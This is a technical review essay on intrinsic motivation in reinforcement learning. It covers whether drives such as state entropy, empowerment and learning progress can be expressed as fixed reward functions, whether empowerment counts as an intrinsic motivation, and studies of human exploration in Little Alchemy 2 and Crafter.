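Biehl and colleagues call their condition on intrinsic motivations "necessary (but not sufficient)". It isn't sufficient because measures of extrinsic value can also meet it. For example, the battery charge a robot expects to have is a function of its beliefs about what its actions will do, and so is the distance from preferred outcomes. Biehl and colleagues regard that distance as encoding extrinsic value and mostly leave it out, though they point out that a designer could add it to any of the other motivations.

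Whether the condition is necessary depends on how the agent keeps track of its learning. Two robots could have identical beliefs about a ball, though one learned them in the past minute and the other a year ago. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, which compares stored prediction errors, could give the first robot a high score for playing with the ball and the second a score of zero, because their memories differ. Biehl and colleagues acknowledge that a motivation could depend directly on memory, but they assume that it doesn't, because the motivations they discuss don't need it. Their condition would admit a forward-looking version of learning progress, in which the robot uses its present beliefs to work out how much it expects to learn. This expected learning is the information-gain term in expected free energy.

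## Which of these drives can be written as a reward function

Oudeyer and Kaplan wrote every drive on their list as a reward *r*(*e*ₖ, *t*), where *t* allows the same event to be rewarded differently each time it happens. The reward function of ordinary reinforcement learning, *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), doesn't allow this because it stays fixed while the agent learns. A drive can therefore be a reward in Oudeyer and Kaplan's sense without being a reward function. This is true of some drives that use information theory, but not all.

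### Scoring a policy by how it spends its time

A policy's occupancy is the share of time it spends in each state, or in each combination of state and action. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step at its charger, −1 for each step stuck against a wall and 0 otherwise. If it spends 30 per cent of its time at the charger and 10 per cent stuck, its average reward is 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.2 per step. In general, a policy π with occupancy *d* scores

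$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d_\pi(s,a)$$

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that this well-known formula also covers discounted rewards if the occupancy gives more weight to earlier steps. If the reward also depends on the next state, *r*(*s*, *a*) is the average reward over the possible next states.

Because the rewards are fixed numbers, mixing two policies averages their scores. A robot that follows one policy in half of its runs and another in the rest gets a score halfway between theirs, and this can't be higher than the better policy's score. So if a mixture of two policies can satisfy a drive better than either policy alone, no fixed reward function ranks policies the way the drive does.

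The entropy of visited states fails this test. Researchers use it as an objective when they want an agent to explore without a task, because it is highest when the agent divides its time evenly among all the states. Suppose each run starts at a fork between two rooms, and the door locks behind the robot, so it spends practically the whole run in the room it chose. Let a fixed reward function give *a* for time in the left room and *b* for time in the right one:

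| Policy | Entropy of occupancy | Score under the fixed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 0 bits | *a* |
| Always go right | 0 bits | *b* |
| Go left in half of the runs | 1 bit | (*a* + *b*)/2 |

The third policy would be strictly best only if the average of *a* and *b* were larger than both, which is impossible. If *a* equals *b*, all three policies tie. Zahavy and colleagues make the same argument more generally. Every fixed reward function has a best policy that involves no randomness, but in some worlds only a random policy maximises entropy.

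If the doors don't lock, a reward of 1 for each change of room will make the robot spend half its time in each room. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a general method for producing any behaviour that needs neither chance nor memory, which is to give a reward of +1 for each action that matches the behaviour and −1 for each action that doesn't. But the designer has to work out the best behaviour first, and the reward still doesn't measure entropy. A robot that picks a room at random and stays there would get no reward for changing rooms, although its occupancy over many runs also has an entropy of 1 bit.

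### Empowerment and the locked door

Empowerment can be written as a reward function as long as the world's rules, the agent's sensors and the number of steps it looks ahead stay the same. Each state then has one empowerment value, whatever the agent's policy, so a designer could calculate the values in advance and put them in a table. The effective empowerment that Song and colleagues estimated for language-model agents depends on the policy and cannot be written this way. At the two-sided button, always pressing left or always pressing right scores 0 bits, while pressing each half of the time scores 1 bit. These are the same scores as for entropy in the locked rooms.

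A change in the world can make a table of empowerment values out of date. Suppose a robot stands in a narrow corridor in front of an open door. In one step it can go through the door, go back or stay where it is, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If someone locks the door, the robot has only two options and its empowerment falls to 1 bit. Its reward has changed, although its position and the formula are the same. By contrast, a reward of 1 for reaching a charger behind the door would stay the same, though the robot would be less likely to get it.

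The designer could add the lock to the description of the state, so that the square has one value when the door is open and another when it is locked. But this works only for changes the designer has thought of. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove the related result that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments, yet no single reward function that works in all of them. A designer who isn't sure which environment the agent will be in may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward.

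*A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning* (Magrans de Abril and Kanai, 2018) treats the empowerment reward as fixed by assuming that the agent already has a model of what its actions do. If the agent were still learning that model, its estimate of its own empowerment, and therefore its reward, would keep changing even if the world stayed the same.

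### Counting knowledge as part of the state

Information gain also changes when the world stays the same, because it depends on what the agent already knows. Suppose a robot has a toy with four buttons and four lamps, and knows that each button lights a different lamp but not which one. There are 24 possible wirings, so the robot starts with log₂ 24, or 4.58 bits, of uncertainty. The first button could light any of the four lamps, so pressing it provides 2 bits of information. The second provides 1.58 bits, the third provides 1 bit, and the fourth provides none because only one lamp is left. Assigning each button a fixed reward can't reproduce these values, since the same button provides 2 bits if pressed first and none if pressed last.

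A fixed list is possible if we count the robot's knowledge as part of the state. Let *b* be the robot's belief about the wiring before a press and *b′* its belief afterwards. The reward is then a fixed function of the old state and the new one:

$$R(b, b') = H(b) - H(b')$$

Learning progress can also be written as a fixed function of the state if the state includes the robot's predictor and its record of past errors. Aubret and colleagues allow for this by letting an internal part of the agent compute the state from its past interactions. The information terms in expected free energy can likewise be written this way only if the state includes the agent's beliefs.

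Adding knowledge to the state makes the problem much larger. The robot can be in 113 states of knowledge about the four-button toy, and nearly 200 million about a toy with ten buttons. If it never forgets, it also can't return to an earlier state of knowledge, so it can't learn that state's value by visiting it repeatedly. A designer can instead leave knowledge out of the state and accept a reward that changes over time. Magrans de Abril and Kanai did this with their curiosity reward, which changes as the agent's predictors learn. They rescale it after each episode, using the average and spread of all the samples so far.

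### Spreading out visits within one run

Memory can also turn the entropy of visited states into an ordinary reward, but only if the aim is to spread out visits within a single run. Suppose a robot alternates between a junction and a side room for four steps, starting at the junction, and can choose either of two side rooms each time. If it remembers its first choice, it can choose the other room the second time. It then spends half of its time at the junction and a quarter in each room, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits.

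Without a memory or a clock, the best the robot can do is toss a coin at the junction. In half of its runs it picks the same room twice, and the entropy is only 1 bit, so its average over many runs is 1.25 bits. But if we pool the runs before calculating the entropy, this robot has spent half of its time at the junction and a quarter in each room, so it scores 1.5 bits, the same as the robot with a memory.

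Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, found that most earlier work used pooled occupancy, even though a robot in the real world may get only one run. They showed that the single-run problem is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with a larger state. For example, the state could include a record of the visits so far, and the reward at the end could be the entropy of that record. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, proved that the best policy for a single run need not be random but may need memory. They also proved that finding this policy is NP-hard, so no known method can find it quickly in every large case.

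This solution doesn't work for pooled entropy. In the locked rooms, every run has an entropy of 0, however good the robot's memory is. The 1 bit appears only when we compare runs.

### Changing the reward after each round

Zahavy and colleagues pursue pooled entropy by changing the reward after each round of learning. In each round the agent has an ordinary reward function, so any standard algorithm can maximise it. Apart from a constant, the reward for a state is −log₂ of the share of time the agent has spent there so far. If the robot has chosen the left room in two rounds out of three, the left room is worth 0.58 and the right one 1.58, so it goes right in the fourth round. Both rooms are then worth 1. (A room that the robot had never visited would be worth an infinite amount, so a program has to cap the reward.)

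The solution is a mixture of the policies from the separate rounds, not any single one. The agent picks one of them at random at the start of each run, and the mixture's occupancy approaches the best possible one as the number of rounds grows. Under the assumptions of the analysis, the upper bound on the remaining shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. Reward is enough to reach such a goal, as the paper's title says, but no single reward function in the sequence expresses the goal.

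The guarantee holds only if a mixture never scores worse than the average of its parts. Entropy has this property, but predictive information doesn't. If a robot walks around a ring of four squares, always clockwise or always anticlockwise, its predictive information is 2 bits, as for any regular cycle through four states. If it tosses a coin at every step to choose its direction, 1 bit of uncertainty about the next square remains, and its predictive information falls to 1 bit. A random mixture of two good policies can therefore be worse than both. In the locked rooms, a mixture is better than both. The reading never changes during a run, so either policy alone scores 0 bits, but going left in half of the runs scores 1 bit when we pool the readings.

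For objectives that lack the property, the method gives only upper and lower limits on the best possible score. Zahavy and colleagues identify DIAYN's objective as one of these. DIAYN is a popular method that trains an agent to acquire varied skills by maximising the mutual information between a skill and the states the agent visits while using it.

The ring also shows why a fixed reward can't replace predictive information. It could make either the clockwise or the anticlockwise robot best. But if it made both best, stepping in either direction would be equally good on every square, so the robot that tosses coins would do just as well.

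### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising an expected sum of rewards. Abel and colleagues tested this by supposing that a designer divides an agent's policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, then asking whether some fixed reward function would make exactly the acceptable ones best. In one of their counterexamples, which resembles the ring, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, but any direction is acceptable. No fixed reward function can express this task.

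*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact rule for when a fixed reward function exists. The designer must be able to list the allowed actions for each state separately and accept every policy that keeps to the lists. "Always move in the same direction" breaks the rule because the direction allowed on one square depends on the direction taken on the others. "Play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" also breaks it, because any fixed reward that makes this policy best makes always playing rock equally good.

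Abel and colleagues also devised an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. It calculates the occupancies of the acceptable policies and of those that differ from them by one action, then searches for rewards that rank the acceptable ones higher. In tests on random tasks in worlds with a few states, nearly every setting included some tasks that no reward function could express. Such tasks were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

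Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals a reward function can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between lotteries that lead to different histories. They prove that a fixed reward function, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent the preferences if and only if these meet five conditions:

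- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* is at least as good as *C*, then *A* is at least as good as *C*.
- **Independence:** if *A* is better than *B*, a coin toss between *A* and *C* is better than a coin toss between *B* and *C*.
- **Continuity:** if *B* ranks between *A* and *C*, some lottery between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.
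- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same first step to two histories may shrink the difference between them by a factor γ, but can't reverse it.

The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. These alone guarantee a reward, but it may depend on the whole history. The reward at each step is how much that step raises the value of the history so far. Information gain can be written as a reward in the same way, if histories that leave less uncertainty are more valuable.

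These conditions help explain why the drives gave different results. Pooled entropy violates independence. It rates "always left" and "always right" as equally good, so independence requires that mixing each of them half and half with "always right" give equally good results. But mixing "always left" with "always right" gives an entropy of 1 bit, while mixing "always right" with itself leaves the entropy at 0.

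Learning progress violates temporal γ-indifference when we leave the robot's knowledge out of the state. A robot that has played with neither a ball nor a block may expect to learn more from the ball, and so prefer to play with it. If we add the same long session before both options, and the robot masters the ball in that session, it will learn more from the block afterwards, so its preference reverses.

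Empowerment in a fixed world meets all five conditions. But Bowling and colleagues define goals without reference to the environment, and calculating empowerment requires knowing how the environment works. The same history of movements and sensor readings could have a different empowerment score if a door the robot passed had been locked.

Other papers examine goals that don't fit the conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that writing a goal as a reward assumes that its different parts can be compared and traded off. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the proof but argues that biological evolution across generations and bodily goals within a lifetime, such as regulating temperature, both challenge the hypothesis. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) keeps a reward at each step but combines the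 rewards in ways other than adding them up. The method works if the agent can update the result at each step with limited memory, so it could track the largest reward so far, for instance, but couldn't directly calculate the median.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they lead to the same preferences. Empowerment values can be interpreted on their own. In a deterministic world, 2 bits of empowerment means that the agent can bring about four different sensor readings. But if empowerment is an algorithm's only reward, doubling every value would not change the best policy.

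### Four situations compared

The differences between the drives are easier to see in four situations. In the first, the robot is in a dark room where its actions do nothing. In the second, it is in front of a screen that shows one of four patterns at random. It already knows that the room stays dark and that the patterns are random. In the third, it has the four-button toy but hasn't pressed anything yet, and in the fourth, it has the same toy and knows the wiring.

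| Drive | Dark room | Random screen | Toy being learned | Toy mastered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (chance of a wrong guess) | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 at first, falling to 0 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 on average | Above 0 | 0 |
| Information gain from trying a new button or looking again | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits at first, falling to 0 | 0 bits |
| Empowerment, given what the robot knows | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits at first, rising to 2 | 2 bits |
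| Entropy of readings | 0 bits | 2 bits | Up to 2 bits | Up to 2 bits |
| Predictive information | 0 bits | 0 bits | Up to 2 bits | Up to 2 bits |

With either toy, the last two rows depend on how the robot plays. If it keeps pressing the four buttons in a regular order, the entropy of its readings and its predictive information are both 2 bits. If it presses them at random, the entropy is still 2 bits but the predictive information is 0. The table leaves out expected free energy because a suitable set of preferences could make any of the four situations the best one.

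Empowerment and learning progress are both zero in the dark room and at the random screen, but they differ at the mastered toy. Once the robot knows the wiring, it has nothing left to learn, even though it can still light whichever lamp it chooses. A robot driven by learning progress will therefore move on to something else, while one driven by empowerment will stay within reach of the buttons without needing to press them.

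The two drives also change in opposite directions as the robot learns. Before the first press, every lamp is equally likely to light whichever button the robot chooses, so it does not yet know how to control which one lights. After one press, it can choose between the lamp it has seen and an unknown one, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. This rises to 1.58 bits after two presses and 2 bits after three. Over the same presses, the information it would gain from trying a new button falls from 2 bits to 0.

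A robot that maximised only its next-step empowerment would have no more reason to approach an unfamiliar toy than to stay in the dark. Magrans de Abril and Kanai describe curiosity as a flow of information from the environment to the agent, and empowerment as a flow in the opposite direction. Like Salge and colleagues, they suggest using curiosity first and empowerment second, with both drives using the same model of what actions do.

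### Adding a drive to a task reward

Usually a designer wants an agent to do a task as well as explore. Aubret and colleagues describe a weighted sum as the main way to combine the two:

$$r = \alpha\,r_{\text{int}} + \beta\,r_{\text{ext}}$$

The weights set an exchange rate between the two rewards. With α at 0.5 and β at 1, one bit of information-based reward is worth half a point of task reward. The scale of each reward now matters, because doubling only one changes the exchange rate.

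If both rewards are fixed, so is their sum, and mixing policies still can't do better than the best policy. The agent's behaviour can therefore change abruptly as the designer adjusts a weight. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step at a charger in a dead end. Its one-step empowerment is 1 bit there and 2.32 bits in the open. With β at 1, a step at the charger earns 1 + α and a step in the open earns 2.32α. If we ignore travel time, the robot should stay at the charger when α is below about 0.76 and in the open when it is above, and no weight makes it strictly better to divide its time.

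Adding pooled entropy leads the robot to divide its time. Suppose the left room gives a reward of 1 and the right room gives 0, and the designer adds the entropy of the robot's occupancy with a weight of 1. The robot does best by going left in two thirds of its runs, for a total of about 1.58 (0.67 from reward and 0.92 from entropy), compared with 1 for always going left. It will keep giving up a third of its task reward unless the weight changes. Zahedi and colleagues suspected a similar loss when they kept a constant weight on predictive information for their walking robots.

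A reward for learning is a more limited distraction from the task because, without discounting, the robot's lifetime information gain can't on average exceed its initial uncertainty. Working out the four-button toy yields at most 4.58 bits. The bonus therefore tends to fade, leaving the task reward to guide the robot's behavior. An empowerment bonus continues indefinitely, and would give the robot 2,000 bits for staying beside the mastered toy for 1,000 steps.

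The best policy for a sum of rewards may also be very different from an average of the best policies for each. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat has one goal of getting a large cheese and a small blue one, and another of getting the same large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging its best routes for the two goals could take it straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. If it combined the goals before planning, it would collect all three.

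A designer can set a minimum instead of choosing an exchange rate. For example, the robot could spend as much time as possible at the charger while averaging at least 1.5 bits of empowerment. It would spend about 62 per cent of its time at the charger and the rest in the open. No fixed α makes this division uniquely best. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such limits can violate both independence and continuity. Zahavy and colleagues extend their method, in which the reward changes, to handle these goals. In this example, the weight on empowerment would rise while the robot's average was below 1.5 bits and fall while it was above.

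## Whether empowerment counts as a motivation

In a world with fixed rules, a designer can write empowerment as a reward function. The same is true of battery charge, so this alone doesn't make empowerment an intrinsic motivation. The definitions disagree about whether it is one. In the table, "stated" means the authors classify empowerment themselves, and "inferred" means the classification follows from their definition.

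| Definition | Does it admit empowerment? | What the answer turns on | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and Deci | Doubtful | The activity has to be satisfying in itself | Inferred |
| Oudeyer and Kaplan | Yes | Interest depends on comparing information, whatever it means | Stated |
| Schmidhuber | No | The reward has to measure improvement in a model of the world | Inferred |
| Barto and Singh | Yes, to a degree | How indirectly the rewarded behaviour contributes to fitness | Inferred |
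| Baldassarre | In part | The signal comes from the brain or controller, but its function should be to build knowledge or skill | Inferred |
| Biehl and colleagues | Yes | The value depends on beliefs about what actions will do, and needs no goal | Stated |

Oudeyer and Kaplan list empowerment as a "reward measure". Their definition requires interest to depend on comparing stimuli, but the stimuli can be imaginary, so empowerment qualifies even though an agent can calculate it without sensing anything new. For example, an agent at a two-sided button compares the reading it would get from pressing left with the one it would get from pressing right. If they are the same, its empowerment is 0.

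Oudeyer and Kaplan accept empowerment as a motivation, but they write that it "pushes an agent to produce sequences of actions" that can carry the most information to its sensors. An agent built this way would keep pressing buttons, whereas the agents that Salge and colleagues describe go where they could press buttons and may then do nothing. Oudeyer and Kaplan's version of empowerment therefore sounds more active than the usual one.

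Biehl and colleagues say that intrinsic motivations are defined by their ability to serve as a "goal-independent motivational core". Empowerment fits this easily. But Biehl's co-authors include Daniel Polani, who helped introduce empowerment, and Christian Guckelsberger and Christoph Salge, who have both worked on it. *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* (Guckelsberger and Salge, 2016) also states that maximising empowerment meets Oudeyer and Kaplan's criteria. Much of the explicit support therefore comes from people who developed the measure.

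Empowerment appears not to count under Schmidhuber's definition, and this is the clearest of the inferred verdicts. Once a robot has mastered the four-button toy, its model has nothing left to improve, yet its empowerment stays at 2 bits. On Barto and Singh's continuum, the answer depends on the agent's environment. Having many options usually helps an animal only later, which puts empowerment towards the intrinsic end. Among predators, however, a second escape route could save the animal's life within seconds, which moves empowerment towards the extrinsic end.

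Empowerment meets one of Baldassarre's two criteria for intrinsic motivation but not the other. The signal has the right source, because the agent computes it from what it knows about its own actions, not from a shortage in its body. But Baldassarre and colleagues describe the computational kinds of intrinsic motivation as measures related to acquiring information or learning skills. A robot's empowerment rises when someone unlocks a door in front of it, even though the robot has become no more skilled.

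Ryan and Deci's theory is the hardest to apply to empowerment. Its need for competence derives from White's effectance motive, which an agent satisfies by producing effects, but an agent can have high empowerment without producing any.

### Keeping options open for later

Empowerment looks like an extrinsic motivation on Ryan and Deci's definition. A student who works hard at mathematics because good grades will keep many careers open to her is extrinsically motivated, even if she has no particular career in mind, because she values the work for what it may lead to. Similarly, Klyubin and colleagues recommended empowerment because an agent that doesn't yet know what it will need should stay where it can do many things, which makes those options a means to goals the agent may have later.

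The reply is that a drive's purpose can differ from what the agent acts on. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* distinguishes proximate from ultimate explanations. A proximate explanation describes the mechanism that selects a behaviour, such as an urge to learn, while an ultimate explanation gives the reason evolution produced that mechanism, in this case that learning helps in many situations. Acting on the mechanism does not always serve its purpose, since a mostly beneficial mechanism may reliably cause harmful behaviour in some circumstances.

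Two robots illustrate the difference. Both are standing in the open when they learn that the only task they will ever have is at a charger in a dead end. The first robot sought options because its task was unknown, so it goes to the charger. The second maximises its empowerment one step ahead, so it stays where it is. Staying there is useless to its designer, but it shows that the robot doesn't treat options as a means to a task. The student resembles the first robot if she would drop mathematics once she was promised a job that doesn't require it.

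If usefulness disqualified a drive, curiosity would fail too, since it also builds knowledge and skills for later use.

Even with this reply, empowerment doesn't fully satisfy Ryan and Deci's definition, which is about doing an activity. A robot driven by learning progress crosses a room to play with a ball, while one driven by empowerment may cross the room and just stand in the middle. We can say that the second robot values being there, but it isn't doing anything there for its own sake. Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition avoids this problem because it covers "an activity or an experienced situation".

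### Acting as if

An animal that likes bright places will often end up in the open, where it can move in any direction. An observer could predict where it goes by calculating its empowerment, even though the animal responds only to light. Perhaps empowerment is only ever an observer's description of behaviour. For living organisms, the behavioural hypothesis of Salge and colleagues is only that they act as if they were maximising empowerment.

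Whether empowerment counts as a motivation depends on how the particular agent works. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), the agent doesn't know at first what its actions do. It learns a model from experience using Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and uses that model to approximate its empowerment by random sampling. This estimate helps determine what the agent does, so the agent would act differently if the calculation were changed.

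Guckelsberger and Salge discuss two less direct possibilities. They cite Mohamed and Rezende, who argued in 2015 that a neural network can learn from past experience to act as if it were maximising empowerment, without an explicit model of what its actions do. Empowerment then helps explain how the network came to behave as it does, but the trained network needn't calculate it before acting. An organism might also maintain its empowerment through separate processes that each regulate one bodily condition. Its motives would then be hunger, thirst and the like, and empowerment would describe their combined effect.

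An experimenter could tell some of these agents apart by darkening the field and putting a lamp in a burrow. The animal that likes light would go into the burrow, while the agent that calculates its empowerment would stay in the field. A trained network might do either, especially if it had never encountered a bright burrow. The objection therefore succeeds against the animal but not against the agent that calculates its empowerment. In the loose sense of "drive", though, both had a drive for empowerment before the lighting changed.

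### Whose value it is

Even when an agent calculates its empowerment and acts on it, a designer has chosen the formula, the sensors and the number of steps to look ahead. The value may therefore belong to the designer rather than the agent. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, make this objection to artificial motivations in general. They draw on enactive cognitive science, which holds that things matter to a living creature because it has to keep itself alive.

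Froese and Ziemke were responding to design principles by Rolf Pfeifer and colleagues, one of which was to give a robot a value system for judging whether its actions are good or bad. They start with the example of a thermostat. An observer can describe it as pursuing a temperature, but a person set that goal. Behaving as if it had a goal therefore doesn't show that a system's goal is its own.

Froese and Ziemke also don't think an extra signal would give a robot motivation. They discuss a robot that Parisi designed with two inputs representing hunger and thirst. The inputs affected what the robot did, but Froese and Ziemke argue that saying it wanted a drink would be metaphorical at best, because the inputs only made the path from its sensors to its motors more complicated and an outside observer supplied their meaning. By the same reasoning, an empowerment score in an ordinary robot would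 be another number whose meaning came from people.

What the robot lacks, on this view, is a self for things to matter to. The philosopher Hans Jonas asked whether a torpedo that seeks its target is a whole that could be the bearer of a purpose, or merely a mechanism with sensors and a motor. A torpedo can lie in a store for years without doing anything and still be a torpedo. An organism has to keep taking in energy and material, or it will cease to exist. Froese and Ziemke derive two requirements from this contrast:

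- **Constitutive autonomy:** the system has to generate its own identity, as a cell does by continually rebuilding itself.
- **Adaptivity:** the system has to regulate its dealings with the world in relation to the limits within which it can survive.

Froese and Ziemke use "intrinsic" differently, calling a goal intrinsic if the system generates it for itself. An animal's hunger should qualify, although Oudeyer and Kaplan class hunger as extrinsic. Their typical case of intrinsic motivation, a robot that seeks surprises because an engineer programmed it to, would not qualify under Froese and Ziemke's definition.

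The enactive argument requires that the agent's own existence be at stake, whoever fixed its values, so it isn't answered by pointing out that evolution fixed animals' values too. Guckelsberger and Salge try to show that empowerment can meet this requirement.

They begin with an agent that has to find energy and repair itself, which requires it to affect the world and perceive the results. If its empowerment falls to 0, it can't do either, and they infer that it will eventually fall apart unless something outside rescues it. They therefore treat zero empowerment as the limit of its survival. They consider this a better indicator than energy, because a robot that is switched off can still have a full battery but has no empowerment.

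By keeping its empowerment above 0, an agent preserves its ability to keep doing so. Guckelsberger and Salge compare this circular process to autopoiesis, the biologists Maturana and Varela's term for how a living system maintains its own organisation. They conclude that such an agent meets the first requirement.

To meet the second requirement, the agent has to notice danger before it reaches the limit. Guckelsberger and Salge imagine an agent crossing a narrow bridge in the wind. Suppose it has 2 bits of empowerment anywhere on the bridge and none if it is blown off. If the chance of being blown off at the next step is 1 per cent in the middle and 20 per cent at the edge, its expected empowerment is 1.98 bits in the middle and 1.6 at the edge. An agent at the edge therefore has a reason to move inwards before anything happens to it. Guckelsberger and Salge also cite simulations in which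 agents that maximised empowerment survived on scarce energy.

Guckelsberger and Salge admit that maximising empowerment does not by itself make an agent's existence precarious, so the precariousness has to come from a designer or the environment. They also assume that a boundary between the agent and the world already exists, and say it is unclear whether an agent that arose without direct design would maintain one. Biehl and colleagues later called their claims tentative.

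The first admission weakens the answer considerably. A factory robot with mains power and a repair crew could maximise empowerment without depending on it for survival, so Froese and Ziemke's objection would still apply. If a robot does have to feed and repair itself, some of its other drives, such as one for energy, also help keep it in existence. Empowerment may cover more threats than energy does, but the robot's precarious existence is what makes the value its own.

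Zero empowerment is also less closely linked to death than they suggest, because empowerment is measured over a limited number of steps. A robot that shuts down for an hour and restarts on a timer has zero empowerment over the next ten seconds, but it recovers without help.

*Living systems* rejects the enactive premise itself, arguing that the dynamic, reciprocal relationship between organisms and their surroundings doesn't justify describing it in terms of purpose, as enactivists do. If so, a precarious existence wouldn't give a robot its own purposes or explain an animal's. Enactivists would need another reason to say that hunger belongs to the animal while empowerment belongs to the robot's designer.

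### Satisfaction left out

Some people do puzzles because they enjoy them. Nothing in the formula for empowerment corresponds to enjoyment, and there is no evidence that the robots and programs that calculate it feel any. If a motivation has to be inherently satisfying to be intrinsic, these agents have no intrinsic motivation.

The computational definitions leave satisfaction out on purpose. Oudeyer and Kaplan quote Ryan and Deci's description of a person "moved to act for the fun or challenge entailed", but their own definition mentions only interest. Biehl and colleagues also quote Ryan and Deci, and suggest the concept helps explain experiences such as fun. But they describe the computational versions as imitating psychological motivations, and define them by their independence from goals. An engineer can therefore check whether a program meets the definition without settling whether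 it feels anything.

Findings about human motivation may not carry over to agents driven by empowerment. People whom Deci paid to solve puzzles later spent less of their free time on them, a result known as the undermining effect. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of empowerment and task reward may do little to keep its options open while the task reward is available, but the empowerment term is unchanged when that reward stops. To reproduce the undermining effect, a designer would have to add a rule that lowers the weight on empowerment after the agent receives task reward.

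*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Melnikoff and colleagues as evidence that maximising empowerment goes with flow. If so, empowerment could be part of what makes an activity enjoyable for a person, although a robot could calculate the same quantity without enjoying the activity.

### Players of Little Alchemy 2

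Since people can enjoy what they do, we can ask whether they care about empowerment. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, looked for signs of this in people playing Little Alchemy 2. Players start with earth, fire, water and air, and combine elements in pairs to try to make new ones, such as lava from fire and earth. There are 720 elements to find, but only about one combination in 75 works. The game offers no prize or payment.

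The researchers collected three weeks of play from 29,493 anonymous players, who tried nearly 4.7 million combinations. The average player made 158 attempts and ended with 51 elements.

Brändle and colleagues define the empowerment of an element as the number of different elements it can help to make. Combining life with clay produces "human", which leads to 83 others, while life and space produce "alien", which leads to one. This measure is simpler than channel capacity, although the two are related in a world without chance. The count also includes combinations with elements the player hasn't found yet, so it measures an element's potential rather than what the player can do at that moment.

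Players don't know these numbers, so the team approximated their guesses. They represented each element's name by a list of numbers learned from Wikipedia text, and trained one neural network to predict whether a combination would work and another to predict what it would make. The empowerment of a combination is the chance of success multiplied by the average empowerment of the possible results. If a combination has a 50 per cent chance of working and, when it works, makes a human 80 per cent of the time and an alien otherwise, its empowerment is 0.5 × (0.8 × 83 + 0.2 × 1), or 33.3.

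They compared each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have tried instead. A rival explanation was that players prefer elements they have seldom used:

$$U_e = \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e + 1}}$$

*T* is the number of attempts so far and *t*ₑ is the number that used element *e*, so an element the player has never used scores about three times as much as one used nine times. Both measures helped predict choices, but empowerment had the larger coefficient (0.38 versus 0.22). Players were also more likely to continue when they had recently made empowering elements.

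The wish to make anything new is harder to rule out as an explanation. A combination that fails can't empower anyone, so a player who only wants combinations to succeed will often choose empowering ones. When the team compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures only with failures, empowerment still predicted what players chose, but its coefficient was 0.08. That analysis used the game's true structure instead of the networks' predictions, so the two coefficients aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of the apparent preference for empowerment may be a preference for success. Players also tended strongly to reuse whatever they had just used, partly because the game leaves those elements on the screen.

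In a second experiment, the researchers recruited 97 people to play Tiny Alchemy, a simplified version of the game, and 98 to play Tiny Pixels. Tiny Pixels had the same combinations but used scrambled pictures and nonsense names to remove the elements' meaning.

| | Tiny Alchemy | Tiny Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attempts | 466 | 159 |
| Average number of elements at the end | 89 | 28 |
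| Coefficient for empowerment | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Coefficient for seldom-used elements | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Players stopped preferring empowering elements when they couldn't tell what the elements were. This doesn't show that meaning is part of the drive, because someone who wants options can't act on that wish without some idea of which elements provide them. Empowerment can be independent of meaning even if a player's estimate of it depends on meaning, as with learning progress in MAGELLAN.

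These results show that novelty and recent use alone don't fully explain how people explore. They don't show why people prefer elements with many uses. In this game, such elements also help complete the collection, and players of the two smaller games received money for making new elements. The instrumental objection therefore applies to the players too. Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that other strategies might explain the same choices, such as aiming to make a solar cell or trying to learn how the game works.

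Telling players that they have only one move left could separate these explanations. A human would then be no more useful than an alien. If players still preferred to make the human, they might value the options for their own sake, although they could also be acting out of habit or like the idea of making a human.

Adults may also differ from children. *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* compares the two groups in a game of the same kind. It builds on earlier findings that children seek out uncertainty more than adults do, and examines how much the groups' different experience and assumptions affect how they explore.

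### People and agents in Crafter

Lidayan and colleagues compared people with artificial agents in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and try to stay alive. They analysed play by 26 children, averaging about nine years old, and 24 adults, who could each play for up to 20 minutes without a stated goal or visible score. They measured progress mainly by the number of in-game "achievements" each player unlocked, such as collecting a material or making a tool.

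Three kinds of agent also trained for a million steps each. One received a reward for information gain, one for visiting varied states, and one for unlocking achievements and staying healthy. None received a reward for empowerment.

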